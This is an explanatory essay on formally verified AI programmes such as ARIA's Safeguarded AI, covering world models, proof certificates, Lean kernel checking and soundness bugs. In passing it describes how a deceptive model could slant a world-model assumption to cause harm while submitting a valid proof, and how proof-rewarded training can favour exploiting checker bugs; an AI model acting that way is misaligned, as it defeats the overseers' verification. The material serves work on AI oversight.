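# How formally verified AI programmes depend on frontier models for proofs and world models

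## What a verified AI programme asks a powerful model to produce

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system does exactly what its designers have specified. Engineers already apply it to chip designs, aircraft controllers and a few operating systems. Over the past few years, some researchers have proposed extending it to advanced AI, so that an AI system could act in the world only after someone had shown, by proof or a comparably rigorous calculation, that its actions would stay within agreed limits. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59m programme on this idea, called Safeguarded AI, in 2024.

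Proposals for formally verified AI need far more mathematics than specialists could write by hand. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would write it instead. These models usually belong to large companies. In principle nobody would have to take the mathematics on trust, because people would read some of it and a simple program would check the rest.

Verified AI programmes are motivated by dissatisfaction with testing. Before a release, developers put questions to a model and ask skilled users to provoke it into bad behaviour. Such tests can reveal a danger, but a clean result is weak evidence about inputs that nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. It also discusses a self-driving car that covers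 a million miles without an intervention. The car's failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay as they were during the test, and other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together provide.

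The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and how it responds to the AI system's actions. Without one, a proof can only cover the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a slight change to a photograph will not change the label the system gives it. A claim that nobody will get hurt concerns what happens after the output, so proving it requires a description of the surroundings. The description can be incomplete, but it must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err towards allowing too many possibilities.

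The specification is a formal statement, in terms of the world model, of what the system must or must not bring about. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. Harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first thesis of the ARIA programme, gives an example. The world model runs twice with the same unknowns, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. A failure is a case in which somebody is harmed in the first run but not in the second, and the probability of a failure must be below 1 in 10,000.

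The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Its most straightforward product is a formal proof, in which a program can check every step. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker products, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. If the verifier and the world model together establish that the system's behaviour meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret its neural network.

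An invented example, much smaller than any real project, makes these parts concrete. A water tank is 10 m high. Inflow raises the level by anything from 0 to 0.3 m a minute. A pump removes 0.5 m a minute and runs whenever the level is 8 m or more. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 m. If h is the level in metres, q the inflow and t the time in minutes, the world model is

dh/dt = q − 0.5u, with 0 ≤ q ≤ 0.3,

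where u is 1 while the pump runs and 0 while it is off. The controller, which stands in for the AI system, is the rule that sets u to 1 when h ≥ 8 and to 0 otherwise. The specification is h ≤ 10 at all times. Suppose also that the tank starts at some level below 8 m.

The model gives a range for the inflow but no probabilities for the values within it. This is Knightian uncertainty, which Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle alongside ordinary (Bayesian) probabilities. The verifier has to cover every course the inflow could take over time, and there are infinitely many, so simulating any number of them would leave others untested.

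### Why people alone would be too slow

An engineer could write everything about this tank in an afternoon. Engineers have also written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings where they know or can control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues think this manual approach gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions. But for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, they write that a fully manual approach may not produce a sufficiently accurate model, and a machine would have to generate it. One method they describe is to have large language models write probabilistic programs, which use random choices to simulate a system. The AI would then do most of the work. They name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties, and the quality of such models varies so much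 that they grade world models on a scale from 0 to 5.

A proof can be laborious even when the world model is small. Dalrymple and colleagues note that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple computer programs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that people wrote together with formal proofs of its properties. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call this a "gargantuan effort" and conclude that AI would have to build such systems rapidly and at scale for them to protect anyone from advanced AI.

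seL4 shows that people can verify a serious piece of software with great effort. No comparable proof exists for a power grid controlled by a neural network, so the argument for using AI there relies on a forecast of how much the effort would grow. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the ARIA thesis (May 2026), Ammann gives a newer reason for haste, arguing that AI agents now produce software much faster than anyone can verify it. Her example is a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. If code arrives at that rate, people writing proofs by hand will always lag behind.

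### The gatekeeper workflow

In the 2024 thesis Dalrymple, who was then the programme's director, proposed a workflow under the name "gatekeeper". It lets an AI system act only once a checked certificate shows that the system meets its specification. A certificate is any mathematical object that makes a claim cheap to check even if the object was hard to find, and formal proofs are one kind. The claim that the certificate has to support is of the form

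for every C in I, P(unsafe | C) ≤ p,

where I is a family of plausible starting conditions for the deployment, possibly an infinite one, and p is the risk that people have agreed to accept. A test samples some conditions, whereas this statement covers all of them.

The programme starts with a pre-trained frontier model and fine-tunes several copies of it, training each one further for a narrower job.

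The first group of copies writes the world model and the specification by proposing patches, which are small changes to a shared document, like those programmers make to shared code. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns the outcome into patches to the specification. Another talks to scientists and other expert users and proposes patches to the world model, and further copies base theirs on scientific papers or data. The thesis lists the skills this takes, such as extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings or pictures of charts, cleaning up inconsistent records, turning a published paper into equations, and conjecturing a mathematical model from measurements alone. For the tank, a model could read the pump's data sheet and a year of flow records, then propose the line that sets the inflow between 0 and 0.3 m a minute.

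People then audit every patch before it enters the version control system, which records each accepted change to the specification and the world model. The models must therefore be written in a language that people can read and that is precise enough for formal methods. An auditor of the tank model would want to know where the figure of 0.3 came from, and whether the records include a wet winter.

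Once there is a full specification, one copy of the frontier model is trained with a variant of reinforcement learning, i.e. training by trial and reward, to become a controller that does its task well and is easy to verify. Another copy searches for a certificate that this controller meets the specification. When an attempt at verification fails, the software can return a counterexample, a specific situation in which the controller breaks the specification, which can then be used as new training data for the controller. The thesis leaves the choice of certificate open to give the searching model the most freedom to construct a sound argument.

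The certificate goes to a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects it. Dalrymple wants people to formally verify the checker too. If the checker rejects the certificate, the controller is not deployed. If it accepts, the controller can be deployed, but under the thesis, groups of stakeholders make the final decision after seeing the computed guarantee. In the tank example, the pump controller would be connected to the real pump only after they approve it.

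Dalrymple also considers a variant in which part of the verifier runs continuously beside the deployed system. It would still certify each action before the system takes it, and would switch to a simpler backup controller whenever it could not do so in time.

### Why the authors of world models stay near human level

The workflow diagram in the 2024 thesis labels the copies that write specifications and world models "scale limited to roughly human-level" and the proof search "potentially strongly superhuman". The text likewise assigns the modelling work to "(near-)human-level" systems and describes no such limit for the proof search.

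Dalrymple gives no explanation alongside the labels, but two passages elsewhere in the thesis provide one. In the first, he calls the mathematical models the "root of trust" for the whole certification. The proof assumes they correctly describe what can happen in the deployment environment, so teams of people must audit them. In the second, he says certificates interest him because they allow black-box AI systems to do the hard work of finding proofs without reducing confidence that the proofs are correct.

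The limit exists because people have to check the world model. An auditor has a fair chance of finding an omission or a slanted assumption in the work of an author of about the same ability, as scientists do when they review each other's papers. An author far more able than its auditors could write a world model too intricate for them to follow, or one with a flaw they would never think to look for. The author's ability does not matter for proofs, because a simple program can tell whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In the tank example, the checker would reject a brilliant but faulty proof, but it would accept the figure of 0.3 m a minute whatever the real inflow is, because it has nothing to compare the figure with. Only a measurement or a person who knows the site could show that the figure is wrong.

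It is less clear how firm the limit can be in practice. "Roughly human-level" is a loose measure, and current models are very uneven, so a model may be worse than an expert at judging whether a dataset is representative but much faster at writing the resulting code. Ammann observes that AI systems already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings. A programme that respects the limit might therefore have to keep its best models out of half of the workflow, or give auditors tools that let them follow stronger models. Ammann's version of the thesis relies heavily on these tools, e.g. interfaces that show auditors hidden assumptions and edge cases.

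### Where the idea comes from

The separation of roles is older than the ARIA programme. In his work on the open agency model, Eric Drexler argued that large tasks should not merge planning, decision-making, execution, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". His model describes the roles and how they relate, but does not specify which systems fill them. Copies of one frontier model could therefore fill most of the roles, as in the gatekeeper workflow, with people in those that matter most for control.

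Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, adopted the term in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of a plan. In March 2024 he added a note that his ARIA thesis had largely replaced it. *Gaia Network*, a later proposal in the same line, summarises the plan as to "utilise near-AGIs to build a detailed world simulation", then train the AI inside the simulation and verify there that it respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks.) The plan thus relied from the start on near-human AI to build the world model.

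Tegmark and Omohundro came to a similar position in 2023 by starting from security. They assume an adversary, possibly an AI more intelligent than any person, who will find and exploit every weakness. They therefore rely on proof, since even the most capable system cannot prove a false theorem. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and the check does not depend on whether the AI that wrote the proof shares human aims.

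They divide the work into discovering algorithms and knowledge, writing a specification, writing code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Powerful AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them check that nothing is missing. They conclude that AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan differs from ARIA's in what people would finally deploy. They expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify easily. Instead, AI would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Dalrymple's thesis keeps the network and trains it until verification becomes feasible. Both plans need a very capable prover, an AI system that searches for formal proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan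 also needs an AI that can express everything a network has learned as readable code. They concede that this may take human-level general intelligence if the network has to do it for itself.

The 2023 paper is also much briefer about the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro state that people can model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems precisely and formally, and they devote most of their argument to code and hardware. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for a cryptographic protocol or an operating system, because the specification can refer to the machine alone, but for a hospital or an electricity market it assumes that the hardest part, modelling the system, is already done. The two 2024 documents made the world model a separate component, with its own authors and its own form of checking, and most later disagreement about the approach concerns this component.

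### Capability, access and trustworthiness

A programme of this kind can depend on how capable frontier models are, whether it has access to them, and whether it can trust them, and each of these can change independently of the others.

The most obvious dependence is on capability. A checker can only accept a certificate that someone has found. If no available AI model can write a usable model of a real power grid, or find a certificate for a neural controller on that grid, the workflow produces no verified controller. The gatekeeper fails safely in this case, because it never connects the controller to the grid, but operators who want the benefits of AI may then deploy a system without any guarantee.

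Even if a sufficiently capable model exists, the programme needs access to it. The 2024 thesis assumes that the programme can copy a frontier model and train it further, which for most training methods requires the model's parameters. Developers publish the parameters of some models (open-weight models), so anyone with the hardware can run and retrain them. Other models are closed, and customers can use them only through the owner's service, on terms the owner can change. ARIA has since cancelled its plan to fund its own fine-tuning, which makes it more of a customer than the thesis foresaw. A certificate remains valid if the owner withdraws the model, but somebody will have to find a new one when the controller or the tank changes.

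The design aims to remove the need to trust the model, but it succeeds only in part. If the checker is sound, the proofs it accepts are valid whether the model is honest or deceptive. World models and specifications are protected by human audit, and how well that works depends on the model that wrote them. Ammann writes that, as verification scales up, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she lists among the programme's open questions how far the benefit from AI still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". In the tank example, a model tampered with to cause a flood would gain nothing by submitting a false proof. It would do better to write 0.3 m a minute into the world model when the flow records show a higher figure, and then submit a correct proof.

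## Checking a proof that an untrusted model has found

An untrusted model gains nothing from a false proof because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some time with pencil and paper, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds, and the result does not depend on who supplied the factors.

Tegmark and Omohundro treat a formal proof as a string of symbols. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the permitted length, while a simple checker takes time proportional to the length of the one candidate it checks. Anything that shortens the search is therefore welcome, whatever its source. They expect AI to help by splitting problems into smaller ones. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but searching for two halves of 20 symbols separately involves about 2 million candidates in total.

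According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in pure mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, which is more than anyone could read. A day later the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. If the report is accurate, trust in a major theorem now depends on a mechanical check.

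### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Dalrymple takes the idea of a certificate from McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, who wrote about certifying algorithms in 2011. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with enough extra information for a checking program to confirm it, and the checking program must be simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand.

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If this is possible, a certifying algorithm returns a seating plan, which the host can check against the list of quarrels. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carol and Carol with Ann. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can check either answer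 without knowing how the algorithm works or whether its programmer was competent.

Tegmark and Omohundro credit George Necula's 1998 thesis with first proposing proof-carrying code, which applies the same idea to software from strangers. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The recipient's computer uses the program it received to work out what must be true for that program to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes exactly this. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the recipient rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. Early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which, for example, stops a program from treating an ordinary number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove much more ambitious properties, because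 machine learning can discover proofs too complex for people to create.

In his 2022 post, davidad extended the principle to the search itself, saying that an AI model's guesses should affect how long a verification algorithm takes but never whether its answer is correct. Branch and bound works this way. To show that a neural controller never lets a tank overflow, the algorithm divides all possible situations into boxes and computes a cautious upper limit on the water level for each box. If the limit for a box is too high, it splits the box and tries again. An AI model can suggest which box to split and where. A run may need a few hundred boxes or billions, depending on how good the suggestions are, but a completed run has always covered every situation. Dalrymple's thesis proposes the same use of neural networks for NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check although nobody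 knows a method that finds them quickly in every case.

He also allows a weaker kind of certificate for probabilities that are too hard to bound exactly. The AI model estimates them by random sampling and provides a record of the run. An untrusted model could skew the estimate by choosing favourable samples, so the checker confirms that the random numbers match a public source that the model could not influence, and that the record follows the algorithm.

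### An invariant for the tank

In the earlier description of the water tank, the pump reacts to the level at once. A real controller reads its sensor at intervals, so suppose that this one reads the level once a minute and leaves the pump alone until the next reading. If hₙ is the level at reading n, and qₙ is the height that the inflow adds during the following minute, the world model becomes

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + qₙ − 0.5uₙ, with 0 ≤ qₙ ≤ 0.3,

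where uₙ is 1 if hₙ ≥ 8 and 0 otherwise. The tank still starts below 8 m, and the level must never exceed 10 m.

An AI model looking for a certificate can propose an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true, whatever the inflow does. Suppose it proposes "the level is at most 8.3 m". This holds at the start, because the tank starts below 8 m. The recipient then checks two cases:

- If hₙ < 8, the pump is off, so hₙ₊₁ ≤ hₙ + 0.3 < 8.3.
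- If 8 ≤ hₙ ≤ 8.3, the pump is on, so hₙ₊₁ ≤ hₙ + 0.3 − 0.5 = hₙ − 0.2 ≤ 8.1.

In both cases the next level is at most 8.3 m. By induction, repeating this step from each reading to the next, the level is at most 8.3 m at every reading. This is below 10 m, so the specification holds at every reading. The specification also holds between readings, because the level cannot fall while the pump is off or rise while it is on.

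Two lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inflow histories, and they are valid wherever the figure of 8.3 m came from. If the model had proposed 8.2 m, the check would have failed, because a level of 7.95 m can rise to 8.25 m a minute later. The tank would still have been just as safe, but the proposal would not have worked as a certificate.

This tank is so simple that the specification could serve as its own invariant, since a level of at most 10 m always leads to another level of at most 10 m. This no longer holds if the pump takes four minutes to start moving water after the controller switches it on, because a level of 9.9 m at the moment of switching could then become 10.2 m. The tank is still safe, because the controller always switches the pump on while the level is below 8.3 m, and four more minutes of inflow add at most 1.2 m. To prove this, somebody has to propose an invariant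 that includes the time since switching, namely that the level is at most 8.3 + 0.3k metres k minutes after switching, for k up to 4. Checking it takes a few more lines of arithmetic. For a power grid, a useful invariant might link thousands of quantities, and the programme wants a powerful model to find it.

Checking a proof can also take a lot of computation. Ammann hopes to use neural certificates, which are functions learned by a neural network that prove a property of the system if they meet certain conditions. The classic hand-made example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Ammann writes that such certificates are far easier to check than to find, which is plausible, but a checker must still confirm that the conditions hold in every state the theorem covers. A large neural controller may have far more cases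 to check than the two above.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI models write formal proofs, which it then checks. The user first writes the theorem statement. For the original tank, without the pump delay, the statement would be that for every starting level below 8 and every sequence of inflows between 0 and 0.3, if the levels follow the equation above, then hₙ ≤ 10 for every n.

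The user or an AI model then writes a series of tactics, instructions such as "use induction" or "solve this inequality". Each tactic is a small program that builds part of the argument. Together they produce a proof term, a full record of the rule used at each step and the facts it applies to. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks every step and checks that the conclusion is exactly the theorem statement. In the tank proof, it would confirm that the induction rule had a proof for the first reading and another for the step from each reading to the next. A faulty tactic does no harm here, because the kernel rejects the proof term it produces.

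Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* distinguishes two ways of separating the trusted core from everything else. In the first, named after the LCF system, only a few trusted functions in the program can create an object of the type "theorem", and all other code has to go through them. In the second, used by Lean and Coq, the system produces a proof term that an independent program can check later. The second design suits a verified AI programme better, because a recipient can check the supplier's proof term with a checker that the supplier has never touched.

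### What a careful recipient does

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the model has no bad intentions, because training that rewards a model for getting proofs past a checker can also reward it for exploiting a fault in the checker. According to the reference, two blue ticks beside the theorem in the editor are enough for everyday work among honest users, but proofs from untrusted sources need further checks.

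The recipient should write the theorem statement before seeing the proof, in an environment that the supplier cannot reach. Lean lets users extend the language, so a line in the supplier's file that looks like "hₙ ≤ 10" might mean something else. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, to which the recipient gives a private copy of the statement, the "challenge". Comparator builds the supplier's files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the proof terms. Outside the sandbox, it replays them through the kernel and checks that they prove the statement in the challenge.

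Isolation is needed because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds the project. The developers write that no meaningful check is possible after one of these programs takes over the recipient's computer. The current sandbox tool has a weakness that Linux 7.1 will fix, and comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a precaution against it. The page also advises recipients to download a ready-built copy of Lean's mathematics library only if they trust that nobody has changed the definitions in it.

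Next, the recipient has Lean list the axioms, the statements that the proof uses without proving them. Lean's logic has three standard axioms. Lean also adds one for any step that the author left unfinished, and another for any calculation whose result the kernel took from compiled code. Suppliers can declare their own axioms, which can be any statement, including the safety claim itself. If a supplier assumed that the tank's inflow never exceeds 0.1 m a minute, the recipient could easily spot the assumption in the theorem statement but, without the list, could easily miss it as an axiom deep in the supplier's files.

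The recipient should then run a second checker, preferably one that other people wrote from scratch. A June slide deck from Lean (2026) lists several alternatives to the C++ reference kernel, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. According to the deck, "disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the built-in kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena runs more than a dozen checkers on a shared set of tests. The fastest takes about a minute and nanoda takes 16 minutes, and several do not return the expected verdict on every test, so the recipient has to choose a second checker carefully.

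The last step is to confirm that the proof concerns the system in use. Ammann points out that recipients who did not produce a verification need good reason to believe that it "pertains to the system in question". The tank proof is about a controller that starts the pump at 8 m. If a technician has set the real device to 9.8 m, the proof is still valid for the 8 m controller, but the level in the real tank can reach almost 10.1 m. For a neural controller, the recipient can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed parameters and compare it with the fingerprint of the parameters in the theorem. In Necula's approach, the recipient's computer derives the statement to be proved directly from the program it is about to run. For suppliers who want to keep details private, Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince a recipient of a claim without revealing the data behind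 it, but she expects that adapting them will need more research.

### What is still left to trust

Lean's developers list what a recipient still has to assume after these checks. The logic must be sound, the kernel and comparator must implement it correctly, the sandbox must hold, and the person who wrote the challenge must not have made a mistake. For verified AI, the most worrying of these is a mistake in the challenge's statement. Henrik Böving (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024) cites a theoretical argument that Lean 3's logic is sound and a thesis by Sebastian Ullrich that sketches how to adapt the argument to Lean 4.

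A proof depends on the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, if it uses compiled code for a long calculation that the kernel would do too slowly. External checkers cannot check such a proof, because they have no access to the compiler. A gatekeeper can refuse these proofs, though checks then take longer. Running the controller also depends on the compiler, because a theorem about source code covers the machine code only if the compiler has translated it correctly. Neural networks add another gap, because the theorem uses exact numbers and the hardware rounds them. Dalrymple's thesis lists, as a stretch goal, software that packages a network with high assurance that the network computes exactly the function that was verified.

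A verified program can also have faults in code that its proofs do not cover. In April 2026, *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) reported two faults found by fuzzing lean-zip, a verified library for ZIP files written in Lean. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. One fault was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The other was in the part of the library that reads archives, which accepted a file's stated size without checking it. Neither fault contradicted any theorem.

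Finally, Tegmark and Omohundro write that checking a proof takes little compute on "extremely reliable hardware", but in their list of open problems they add that the security of the whole system rests on the hardware that checks proofs. There they also call for ways to detect tampering and for sensors with provable accuracy. A recipient can repeat a check on a different machine, but that does not help if the level sensor in the tank gets stuck at 7.5 m, because the pump will then never start.

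### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can be enough for an attacker, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026 and published accounts of them.

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (22 July 2026), a malicious program could exploit the fault only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Recipients who used comparator were safe.

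The next bug was more serious. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' timeline. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it although it was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. The kernel had left out a check on one unusual kind of data type. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator. Nanoda did not share it, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda that had only just been fixed.

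These reports led to a wider review. The kernel section of the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth that the developers call possible. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without a second checker. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its blue ticks beside an absurdly short proof. The security firm had found the fault, in a function for cutting up strings, while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. A later version of Lean fixes it.

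The Hindustan Times article argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is a good argument about accidental errors, but it is weaker against an adversary, who can combine a separate bug from each checker, as Kumar did. AI tools played a part in three of the discoveries above. The ability of the model that wrote a proof therefore matters to some extent, because a very capable model might find faults in a checker that people have missed. Maintainers can also use such models to search for faults before anyone exploits them. Recipients should keep their certificates and check them again after each fix, because patching the kernel does not recheck controllers approved under the old one.

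Many verification tools produce no proof for a separate checker, so the whole tool belongs to the trusted base. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in cvc5, an automated solver that many verification frameworks use to prove logical conditions. The fault, a misplaced overflow check, could have invalidated the verification of cryptographic programs. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier and contributed the fix. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes two formats, Alethe and LFSC, in which solvers can write out their reasoning so that a smaller program can check it.

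Neural-network verifiers, which try to prove properties of a given network, can also be wrong because of rounding. Most use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. If the true worst-case level in the tank were 10.0000001 m and the verifier rounded it to 10 m, it would wrongly report that the controller was safe. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that this happens in practice by finding inputs that broke properties a verifier had reported as proved. Verifiers can avoid these errors by using exact arithmetic or always rounding in the cautious direction, but this makes them slower or their bounds looser. A separate checker would also help, and Dalrymple cites early work on a certified checker for neural networks.

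### Is a few hundred lines enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that checking is simple and give the example of Metamath, whose proof verifier is 300 lines of Python and can check any proof in standard set theory. They are right about Metamath, which does almost everything by substituting expressions into earlier statements and leaves every other detail to the proof. Lean's kernel is larger, "a couple of thousand lines" of C++ according to Böving. It has built-in rules for data types and evaluates definitions itself, which makes proofs shorter and easier to write, but the Collatz bug was in this kind of built-in rule.

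The few hundred lines also exclude the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor, as well as the definitions that verified AI would need. Metamath could in principle check a theorem about a neural controller on a power grid, but somebody would first have to define real numbers, probability, the network and the grid in its language. These definitions cannot make an invalid proof pass, but a reader has to understand them to know what the theorem means. Dalrymple also wants a single certificate language that covers many kinds of argument, from branch and bound to methods for random processes, and each kind needs either its own checking rule or a derivation from simpler ones. A few hundred lines is therefore a fair estimate for a minimal logical core but too low for the checker that such a programme would use. Experts could still review a few thousand lines one by one, which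 nobody could do with the model that wrote the proof.

### What a check leaves open

If the search for a proof fails, the recipient learns very little about whether the system is safe. It may be dangerous, or it may be safe and the prover may have run out of time. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models has a proof, that a computer system without a proof of safety must have some way of becoming unsafe. Even if this is right, a prover may fail to find a proof that exists, and the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to write down. A counterexample is more informative if it is an actual sequence of inflows that takes the level above 10 m. The step from 7.95 m to 8.25 m only shows that the guess of 8.2 m was wrong.

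A successful check establishes only the theorem statement. The statement about the tank leaves out power cuts, a blocked pump, and the garden into which the pump empties the water. It sets no lower limit on the water level, so a controller that kept the tank empty would also satisfy it. It also assumes the inflow limit of 0.3 m a minute.

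## How much verification AI can now do

A checker can only accept proofs that someone has found, so the range of systems a programme like ARIA's can verify depends on how good its provers are. Most of the evidence about provers comes from software, because engineers have verified programs for decades and recorded how much work it took.

Most of the evidence about provers comes from software, because engineers have verified programs for decades and recorded how much work it took.

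### What verification cost before AI

Verification efforts are usually compared with seL4, a microkernel whose creators proved it correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. According to Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, the team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, eleven proving it correct and nine more improving their tools. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the proof, including libraries, at about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines. By 2017 the team had also proved that seL4 can keep applications' information apart and that the compiled machine code behaves like the C, which may explain much of the difference.

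*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, cites a cost of $350 per line of code, or about $3m for the kernel. It also cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is a strong reason to divide a system into parts. If a specification of size n takes n² units of work, k equal parts take k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so ten parts take a tenth of the work. The saving depends on the parts having simple interfaces and no other way to interfere with each other. LionsOS relies on seL4 to keep its parts separate.

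CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a compiler's specification can be one sentence, saying that the machine code must behave like the source code, whereas a kernel's specification is long. Second, CompCert consists of more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a microkernel depend closely on one another. A power grid or a hospital probably resembles the kernel in both respects.

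### What the HACMS red team could not do

seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA, the US defence research agency, to fund HACMS, a programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. It began with a "red team" of professional hackers attacking the unmodified vehicles. They had six weeks with the source code and documentation, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration they made a quadcopter in flight ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

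Researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of code, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that it was memory safe, that it dropped any message without valid credentials, and that it eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. The red team had another six weeks with the new source code and could not break in.

In the next phase, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4, which separated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system running a camera application. This time the red team started with full administrator rights on the Linux side. In a test flight, they destroyed the camera application but could not affect the flight controls. They had no more success against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people.

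Six weeks of failed attacks by one team would be weak evidence on their own, but the evidence is stronger here because theorems explain why the attacks failed. However, HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attackers with physical access. Isolating the flight software from a hacked camera also does not show that the software steers well, which is what the gatekeeper workflow would have to certify in a neural controller. The encouraging lesson for verified AI is that a programme need not verify everything, because a small, thoroughly verified component can protect a much larger unverified system.

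Tests of CompCert also suggest that proofs work where they apply. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his random-testing tool had found in various C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. In about six processor-years of testing, the tool found no case where the verified part compiled a program wrongly.

### Proving that an existing program is correct

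A verified AI programme could use AI to prove that an existing program meets a given specification, to write a program and its proof, or to keep a large system verified while engineers change it. Tests of proving alone are the easiest to interpret, because the model cannot choose a program or specification that is easier to verify.

Several groups have tested models on theorems from seL4, and the early results were poor. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, report that an earlier system proved only 88 of 1,077 theorems. They also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the best general models at the time, a theorem that a person had proved in three steps. Both models invented lemmas and misused seL4's proof commands, and they still failed after several rounds of error messages.

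He and colleagues did much better with far smaller models, proving up to 77.6% of the theorems in the same benchmark. Their model suggests one proof step at a time and Isabelle tries it. Other programs repair suggestions that nearly work and discard any approach that has a counterexample. If the search fails, an automated prover attempts what is left. When people worked with the system, it cut their proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on explanations of existing proof steps. It proved 51.67% of a different set of 660 seL4 theorems, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

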